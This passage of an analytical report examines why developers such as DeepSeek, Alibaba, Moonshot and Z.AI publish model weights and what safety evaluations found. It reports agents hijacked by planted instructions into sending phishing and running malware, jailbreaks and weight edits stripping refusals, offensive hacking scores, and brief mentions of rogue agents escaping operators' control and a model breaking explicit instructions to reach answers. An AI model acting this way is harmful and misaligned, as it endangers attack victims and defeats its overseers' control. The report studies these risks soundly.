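Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, has explained his reasons at greatest length. In July 2024 he gave a rare interview to a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released its V2 model at a price so low that ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies cut theirs. V2 used a new design, multi-head latent attention, that cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual level. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek would give the design away when rivals could copy it.

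Liang argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by keeping its models closed. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned.

| Reason | What Liang said | Who gains most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Engineers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and openness attracts people to the company | DeepSeek |
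| Reputation | Contributing to open source earns respect; it is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" | DeepSeek |
| Ecosystem | Other companies can build products on DeepSeek's models, and China needs its own technical community | DeepSeek and Chinese industry |
| Sharing technology | China should become a contributor after decades of relying on Western inventions | Other developers |
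| Commercial need | Publishing costs DeepSeek nothing, and money has never been the problem | DeepSeek |

Talent and reputation are believable motives for DeepSeek, which did not need outside money. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* also cites some nationalism and engineering pride, because the staff wanted to show that their technology was good enough for foreign firms to use. These motives explain how DeepSeek gains from publishing, but they don't show that the public does.

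Most of the developers' arguments support publishing research more than publishing weights. Liang spoke of open source and scientific papers together, in answer to a question about a design that rivals could copy from a paper. Engineers can win respect for a new kind of attention mechanism without anyone downloading the finished model. Only the ecosystem argument requires releasing weights, since a company cannot run or adapt a model from a description of it. This difference affects risk, because a paper on memory use would not help someone make a poison, while the weights might.

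Liang did not mention misuse, and the interviewer did not ask about it. ChinaTalk observed that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" but not safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Because the interview was for business readers, the omission tells us little about what DeepSeek did internally, but it leaves the company's best-known argument for openness without any discussion of risks. Liang also promised that DeepSeek would not become a closed company, and he made no exception for dangerous future models.

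### What he reportedly told investors in 2026

DeepSeek later sought outside money. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported in May that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. A transcript of a four-hour meeting then leaked. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which translated part of it, warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording, so the transcript is weaker evidence than the 2024 interview.

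In the leaked remarks, Liang made a commercial case that he had mostly avoided before. Anyone can host DeepSeek's models and sell access to them, but he thought this would not destroy the company's own sales as long as it kept its profits moderate. He said DeepSeek set its API price to recover its hardware costs in about ten months, and that other hosts could not match its costs. If it charged a hundred times its costs, he said, others would undercut it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* came to a similar view of the business. It argued that because companies pay nothing under the MIT licence to run the models on their own machines, DeepSeek's business income must come from API customers.

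Liang's commercial argument for releasing weights is better than Zuckerberg's for Llama, which depended on Meta not selling access to its models. But Liang's argument depends on DeepSeek remaining the cheapest host. If a large cloud company learned to run the models for less, he would have a reason to withhold the next model's weights, despite what he promised in 2024.

He also said that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open, and that closing it would not necessarily be an advantage. Google and Meta have kept their most advanced models closed. A developer that immediately opens its best model cannot first learn from how people misuse a hosted version.

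According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Liang did discuss AI that helps to build its own successor. In The Low Down's translation, he said DeepSeek wanted its next model to speed up its own research, and he called this the fastest route to AGI. OpenAI tracks that ability as a danger under its Preparedness Framework. Liang counted it as a benefit and did not discuss the consequences of giving it to everyone.

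### Alibaba's and Moonshot's reasons

Alibaba's reasons for opening Qwen are easier to connect to its income, because it runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has argued that free models lead to more AI applications, which need the computing power Alibaba sells. When Alibaba released Qwen 3 in April 2025, it said it wanted to help researchers, developers and organisations around the world build on the models. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said he wanted Qwen to play a role like that of Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away while earning money from the services around it.

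Alibaba published Qwen 3 in many sizes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so small organisations could use the models. Cheap access and wide adaptation are real benefits, but the cloud argument does not require every model to be open, and Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of that generation, closed.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published Kimi K2 in July 2025. Justin Wong, an engineer who worked on it, argued in a personal post that releasing the weights would win the company a reputation, lead outside programmers to quickly supply tools that a small team could not build, and force Moonshot to make a better model because anyone could check the results. The last reason is useful, and other developers rarely give it. A company that offers only an app can hide a model's weaknesses behind clever software, but not once people run the model themselves. However, this check applies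 to advertised abilities and not necessarily to safety.

The K2 licence fits the idea that Moonshot released the model to build its reputation. Almost everyone could use the model freely, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot also released its later model, Kimi K3, under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

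### The safety evidence for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 with its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. Its researchers tested R1 on public sets of harmful and sensitive questions and on their own test questions. They also tested it in many languages and against jailbreaks, and compared it with leading models from other companies.

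DeepSeek judged the model alone to have a moderate level of safety, comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It judged the model to be much safer with its risk control system, which screens conversations on the company's own service. Only the lower rating applies to a downloaded copy, which does not include that system. DeepSeek recommended that developers who host the model themselves add similar controls.

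DeepSeek's researchers wrote that an attacker could jailbreak R1 to get instructions for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning could make such plans more practical. This was a more direct admission of misuse risk than many Western developers have made. But they compared how often models gave unsafe answers, not how much R1 could help an attacker beyond what was already available. Their comparison also covered R1 as released, not a maliciously fine-tuned version like the one Wallace and colleagues made of gpt-oss.

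Alibaba instead released Qwen3Guard, a family of open models that classify requests and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Using it is optional, as with Meta's Llama Guard, and it does not measure the risk from deliberate misuse.

### What Chinese policy asks of developers

Chinese policy promotes open models but also regulates some uses of them. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for support for open-source communities and projects with international influence. Publishing weights fits this policy, so developers probably face little official pressure to justify a release.

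China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed standards committee published in September 2024, describes several dangers relevant to open weights. It warns that flaws in a foundation model can spread to everything people build on it, a point Google had made to NTIA earlier that year, and that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and these warnings don't set a rule for when to withhold a model.

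The binding rules are interim measures that, since August 2023, have set requirements on content, data and users' rights for companies offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. DeepSeek must therefore satisfy the authorities about its chatbot, but the measures as worded do not govern downloads of its weights in other countries.

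Chinese academics have discussed this gap between promoting open models and controlling their risks. *Open-Source AI*, a July 2025 report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said that disputes over the value and risks of open models had become fiercer, and warned against assuming that the benefits would come automatically. It asked how to respond to the safety risks and proposed an initiative for "responsible" open-source AI. The report is not official policy, but it shows that the risks were openly debated in China.

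### What American evaluators found

The most detailed public test results for these models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1, with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It found that:

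- when testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models;
- software agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware;
- the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1;
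- one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking result is the most useful to a business choosing a model, because the business that deploys the model is the victim. The jailbreak result is a poorer guide to the effect of publishing the weights, though it sounds worse, because a skilled attacker can get past an American open model's refusals too. OpenAI's researchers showed this by training gpt-oss to refuse almost nothing. DeepSeek's weak refusals matter more for casual misuse by people who would try a jailbreak they found online but would not retrain a model.

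The evaluation's framing invites suspicion, since Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also put very different things under one heading. Repeating party narratives is a fault in a source of information, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The cost result depended on which American model CAISI chose for comparison, and it did not last. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI's 2026 test found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

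CAISI also published results that favoured Chinese developers, which makes simple bias a less convincing explanation for its other results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reported that the model beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. The same evaluation contains the figures a developer would need for a marginal-risk argument. The table gives some of them, with the open models in order of release. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether it can fix bugs in real software.

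| Test (% solved) | DeepSeek R1 | R1-0528 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |

Moonshot could have argued from these scores that Kimi K2 Thinking added little danger. The model trailed GPT-5 on every test in the table, and on Cybench it did worse than gpt-oss, which people could already download. On CVE-Bench it beat the best earlier open model shown by only 8.3 points.

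In the same row, modest steps add up. R1-0528 raised the best open score by 9.3 points, OpenAI's gpt-oss by another 6.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking by another 8.3. Each developer could truthfully have called its own contribution small, yet together they nearly doubled the score in under ten months, from 26.7% to 50.5%. Google and OpenAI both warned about this pattern. However, the table leaves out other open models released in that period, and a benchmark score does not measure harm.

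CAISI also found that people were slow to adopt Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Low use reduces expected benefits and probably casual misuse, though a determined attacker needs only one copy.

### Kimi K3 and the eleven days before its weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Before the weights were out, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI described their joint tests of the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Outside evidence about a Chinese model's dangers was therefore available while its developer could still have changed its plans.

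K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin but did better than GLM-5.2, making it the strongest open-weight model in these tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It produced no complete exploits on a benchmark where American models managed 20 of 41, but its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

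Mistral later reported that K3 refused 94% of the hacking requests in public sets of harmful prompts, which seems to contradict the evaluators' findings. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different kinds of request. A model can learn to refuse questions that sound criminal and still help with technical tasks that don't. If that happened here, K3's high refusal rate is weak evidence of how useful it would be to a competent hacker, even before anyone alters the weights.

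The evaluators also gave K3 access to a simulated corporate network and asked it to complete a 32-step attack across four subnets. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 90% chance in 22. These figures are very uncertain, because one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also deliberately vulnerable and had no active defence, so the defenders of a real network might detect the attacker long before the 22nd attempt. Still, gpt-oss scored zero without hints on OpenAI's own simulated networks in August 2025. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's reassuring result no longer holds for all the models people can download.

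Biology raises a similar concern. K3's scores were close to those of Muse Spark 1.0, so under its own rules Meta might have kept such a model closed until it had reduced the risk.

### Unweighed, or weighed in private

DeepSeek's public case may be one-sided because the company never weighed the risks of releasing weights. Liang had two long opportunities to discuss those risks but gave only reasons to publish, and his promise to stay open made no exception for a dangerous model. K3's readiness to help with exploits suggests that Moonshot didn't weigh the risks either, at least in cybersecurity, since refusing to help with technical attacks is one of the few protections that can be built into released weights.

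The other explanation is that developers considered the risks under state supervision and saw no need to publish their conclusions. A company that already answers to regulators has less reason to persuade the public, and in China it may be unwise to discuss publicly what a model could do wrong. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper shows that its staff had thought about misuse by September 2025, although Liang never mentioned it. State requirements also seem to affect the weights themselves. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. One would expect that gap if Moonshot had trained the model to satisfy rules for the Chinese public, but it could also come partly from Chinese-language training text that already reflects official views.

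Both explanations can be partly true, because the risks differ. State supervision gives a developer strong reasons to control what its chatbot tells people in China, but much weaker reasons to measure what a foreign attacker could do with a downloaded and retrained copy. Chinese regulators are not responsible for most of the people such an attack could harm. Clearing a chatbot with the authorities would therefore not show that a company had justified publishing the weights.

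A developer may still have a private assessment, and could publish its main findings without revealing anything useful to attackers. The period between launching a hosted model and releasing its weights may be a practical time to do this. K3's weights were due eleven days after the hosted model launched, and Moonshot could have used that time to answer the British and American findings and say what result, if any, would have made it wait.

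## Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and the dispute over its cyber risk

Z.AI, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In June it had promoted its previous model, GLM-5.2, as open with "no regional limits", a phrase that SemiAnalysis quotes from the model card. CAISI noted that Z.AI had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2.

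### What Z.AI published

Z.AI mainly argued that the model would help defenders, writing on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". It claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. If the count is right, this is more specific evidence of benefit than most developers have given. But Z.AI can scan other people's code without publishing any weights. Defenders do need the weights to run the model themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when closed models declined to help it investigate a breach.

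Z.AI acknowledged in the same post that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, it described the model's hacking skill as "emergent" and wrote that the skill had developed faster than expected. However, Axios reported that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks.

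Z.AI built GLM-5.3 entirely by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. The table shows how this changed its hacking scores, all reported by Z.AI.

| Test | GLM-5.2, open | Kimi K3, open | GLM-5.3, open | Claude Fable 5, closed | GPT-5.6 Sol, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
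| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The models are similar at finding flaws but differ a lot at turning them into attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points above Kimi K3, which people could already download, and 24 points below the closed model Fable 5. A developer could therefore call the added risk small only by using Fable 5 as the baseline. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that nobody had independently verified the scores, though CAISI had put Kimi K3 at 32%, which matches Z.AI's figure.

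The card lists 16 benchmarks and describes the test settings in detail, including the steps Z.AI took to stop the model from cheating. It contains no refusal rates and no results for a maliciously fine-tuned version, which are the results a reader would most want because Z.AI had delayed releasing the weights for safety testing.

### Anthropic's report

On September 29, Anthropic published the most detailed case against the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain if customers or governments come to distrust open ones. In April it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.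 The paper argued that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to everyone, without meaningful safeguards.

Anthropic tested the claim about GLM-5.3's ability by running the models in isolated environments. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be due to chance. Z.AI's much higher score on the same benchmark includes credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four and Mythos Preview at six, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 succeeded at none. Those numbers are too small to show much by themselves, but they are consistent with Z.AI's own scores.

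Anthropic's researchers also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When the researchers altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, the model kept most of its ordinary abilities.

Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" significantly increase what malicious actors can do. Their evidence about the model's ability supports the view that its release had this effect, but the safeguards are probably not the main reason. Better refusals would have slowed casual users but not a competent team with the weights, as experience with Llama 2 and gpt-oss had shown. Kimi K3 had not blocked requests to develop exploits either. GLM-5.3 mostly added skill to what people could already download, and Z.AI could have prevented that only by not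 training the skill or not publishing the weights.

### Replies and outside tests

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* was sceptical. It pointed out that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing and had released two new models days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. It added that open models altered to remove refusals are common, and that running the full GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. The computing requirement does limit lone criminals, but less than it seems, because Z.AI also makes a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. In one Anthropic trial with flaws that were already public, the smaller model built a working exploit for about $20 at Z.AI's prices.

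Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, leads the opposing side in the wider argument. He wants the United States to develop more open models, while Amodei favours more caution (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an MIT Technology Review article). Someone could accept all of Anthropic's measurements and still want American companies to publish more weights, but American models with the same skills would create the same risk. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips on which people run downloaded models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in the same article, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. That is a reason for having good open models in general, but it doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 needed to be so good at hacking.

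Two outside tests make Anthropic's commercial interest a weaker reason to doubt its claims. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by around four months. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. Meta's Muse Spark, which was closed at the time, had solved no such scenarios in April. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. Z.AI did not immediately comment to the newspaper on Irregular's findings.

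When Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source code, the model had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. CyberGym also tests models on known flaws, so GLM-5.3's top score there may exaggerate how well it finds new ones. But Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so memory can't explain all of its success.

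Joshua Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model's skill is only part of the problem. Attackers who use a hosted model risk exposing their methods and targets to its owner, and he thought this had helped to limit their use of AI. GLM-5.2, as an open model, removed that risk. If he is right, an open model can be more useful to criminals than a closed one that beats it on every benchmark. It would also mean that much of the added risk came with GLM-5.2 in June, and that GLM-5.3 added less than Anthropic's comparison with Mythos suggests.

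### How far open models trail the frontier

Shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

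The researchers found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the release dates. They used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.
- On simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out.

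The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was further behind on the simulated networks. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their abilities.

AISI described the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. That is a reasonable use of the number, but AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it, so an open model nearly matched at least one of those jumps quickly, for one kind of task. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

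How many months a model trails stronger closed models also doesn't settle whether its release is justified, because a developer can point out that those models already exist and a critic can respond that defenders now have less time.

### The framework Z.AI helped to write

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published the framework for open-weight models cited earlier in this report. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.AI, and it is the company's fullest public account of how a developer should weigh releasing a model's weights.

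Tse and colleagues divide the benefits into four groups: transparency and oversight, research, adoption and innovation, and the diffusion of power. Most of their examples are familiar from other developers' cases, but a less common one is that testers can attack an open model with the same tools real attackers would use.

They say these benefits do not by themselves determine whether a developer should publish a particular model. The risks they list are misuse, such as the removal of safeguards and the lack of any enforceable way to label AI-generated content, and accidents, such as flaws that spread to everything people build on a model.

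Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than a closed release would, though they promise to add the risk if evidence appears. Recent events give this marginal-risk argument some support. The Straits Times reported that rogue agents had escaped their operators' control at American companies, while there was no evidence of this for Chinese-powered agents. But a closed developer can shut down a misbehaving model everywhere, and nobody can do that with downloaded copies. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke explicit instructions to reach correct answers, which is a reason to investigate the risk further. The framework is also inconsistent, since the "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, that it adopts include loss of control.

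To decide how much risk is too much, they use four dimensions:

- Deployment environment (E) is where and under what oversight people run the model. With open weights this could be anywhere.
- Threat source (T) is who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users with published tricks to groups with resources like a developer's.
- Enabling capability (C) is what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model after further training, rather than what it does as released.
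- Societal resilience (R) is how well society can withstand the harm, for example through better cybersecurity.

A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together outpace what R can absorb. An advantage of this rule is that its result can change as circumstances do. A hacking model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once people have patched the flaws it can exploit. But Tse and colleagues give no units or scores for any dimension and call for a holistic judgement, so two careful reviewers could apply the rule to the same model and disagree, with no way to tell who had made a mistake.

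Their marginal-risk rule bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, those that equal it need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below it need only lighter measures. This baseline is odd because a model can be the most dangerous one attackers can download and still fall well below the best closed model. It is also unclear whether the frontier includes models such as Mythos, which the public cannot use. If it does, the rule becomes more lenient whenever a closed developer builds something dangerous and withholds it from the public.

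### Whether GLM-5.3 would have passed

The framework sorts models into three zones. A green model can go straight to full release, a yellow one needs safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. For a green rating, the risk must be broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the model's refusals or trained it to do harm. GLM-5.3 does not look green on the published evidence. Hacking tests by Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular all count against that rating, and Z.AI has not shown how a retrained copy would behave.

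Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release, in which Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is Z.AI's own post of August 14, which could only describe a plan because the weights were not due for another two weeks. The staging matches what they recommend for the yellow zone, but the controls that made the risk tolerable stopped applying when Z.AI published the weights. Their framework does not specify what evidence a developer needs before publishing the weights of a yellow-zone model.

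Z.AI could still defend the release under the framework by arguing that the partners' two weeks of work had raised society's resilience, or that GLM-5.3 was far enough behind Fable 5 to need less scrutiny. The first argument would need evidence of how many flaws people had fixed by the end of August. The second would conflict with the framework's advice to use lower thresholds for open models. Neither argument would replace a test under hostile fine-tuning, which the framework calls necessary. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to test again whenever they change how they train a finished model, which was the only change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

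The case also shows a gap in their advice on safeguards. They emphasize filtering the original training data, but that would have done little here, since Z.AI added much of the model's hacking skill later, through practice. The equivalent precaution would be to limit that practice in a model whose weights the company intends to publish. That would also make the model less useful to defenders, so Z.AI would have to weigh the reduced risk against that loss, and it has not published any such comparison.

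Nothing in the framework binds Z.AI. It came out more than two months after the weights were released, and Tse and colleagues wrote it as recommendations to developers in general. Meta's and Google's frameworks described what the companies themselves would do, although both left room for judgement. Z.AI staff helped write this one, but in it the company does not promise to rate its next model, publish the results or accept an outside reviewer's decision. Tse and colleagues also repeat others' proposals that developers set up internal committees to govern open releases, but do not say whether Z.AI has one.

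## Releases with little or no published risk justification

Z.AI published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 but did not explain why those scores justified the release. Other developers have published less, and some have released weights without any document about risk. A developer may have run tests it did not publish, as Google did when it left its hostile fine-tuning tests out of the first Gemma report. But when a developer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check its decision to release the weights.

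### Four levels of documentation

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety document | Nothing about risk | xAI's Grok-1 |
| Refusal scores only | How often the unaltered model declines harmful requests | Mistral 7B |
| Dangerous-capability results without a stated decision | What the model can do, but not which result would have stopped the release | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 |
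| A full argument | The threats, the baseline, the tests, and how they led to the decision | OpenAI's gpt-oss |

These levels describe the documents published with a model rather than how dangerous the model is. A developer can release a harmless model without a safety document or publish a long argument for releasing a dangerous one.

Refusal scores are a poor guide to how an altered copy of a model will behave, and they also vary greatly with the choice of test. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) from Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, compares nine open and closed models on two tests. All nine scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, but their scores on the hostile prompts in FORTRESS ranged from 36.0% to 96.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest on FORTRESS but 98.6% on StrongREJECT, so publishing only its StrongREJECT score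 would have made it look about as safe as the others.

### What the counts found

The count most relevant to open weights is in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026). They identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released foundation models in 2025, and selected each one's most downloaded model as of October 15. They checked each model's documentation for five safeguards especially important for open weights: filtering training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and making copies traceable.

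The researchers looked for mentions of five safeguards across ten models and found seven out of a possible 50. Six concerned training data, and the seventh was OpenAI's study of gpt-oss under hostile fine-tuning. They also examined six image and video models, most of them popular for making deepfakes. They found mentions of safety filtering of the data for only two, and no mentions of the other safeguards for any of the six.

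A single sentence counted as a mention, but ordinary refusal training and separate filters did not count. Casper and colleagues warned that "no mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing, so their result is strong evidence about what developers publish but weak evidence about what they do.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, used a larger sample and a cruder method. They searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026 for words from an official US list of AI risks. Almost all the models had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-related fields, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared in the documentation of 256 models. They found that many safety sections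 offered only general warnings, and a word search can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer.

The study also found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many such words its documentation contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many of the words and Alibaba's Qwen team using few. More downloads therefore seem to put little pressure on developers to explain the risks.

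Two other counts are broader. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical subjects, but often fewer than half covered safety-critical ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measured openness rather than risk, found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data.

Two indexes grade whole companies, including their closed products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, although both publish weights, so companies that release weights may disclose a lot or very little. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index. It found that only Anthropic,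 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. The other four, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.AI, had all published model weights.

Developers with a safety framework don't always publish assessments against it. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against the framework it had issued two months earlier. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

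### Grok and Falcon

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model had 314 billion parameters, which made it one of the largest anyone could download. The announcement ran to a few short paragraphs on the model's size and design. It explained that this was the raw model from the end of pretraining, not one tuned for conversation, and it mentioned neither benefits nor risks. Refusal scores would have meant little for a model without refusal training, but xAI could still have reported what it knew about weapons or hacking. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks before, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitment to openness. That may explain the timing, though xAI did not give it as a reason.

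In August 2025 xAI released Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year. He said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The download page explained how to run the model, and the licence forbade people to use it to train other models. xAI had published a draft risk management framework in February and promised a final version within three months, but the final version took about six and came out only days before the weights. xAI published no test results for Grok 2.5 that would have let readers check the release against the framework. It could plausibly have defended the release by pointing out that people could already download DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it did not.

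The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, said somewhat more about Falcon 180B, which it released in September 2023. In the model card, it warned that Falcon was trained mostly on English text and would repeat stereotypes found online. It also advised anyone using the model in a product to add guardrails, and the licence came with an acceptable use policy. The promised paper appeared that November and dealt mainly with data, design and training. These documents cover what might go wrong in a customer's product, but they don't assess how much Falcon could help someone who wanted to do harm, though models of that period were probably too weak for this to be alarming.

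### MiMo: hacking as a skill to improve

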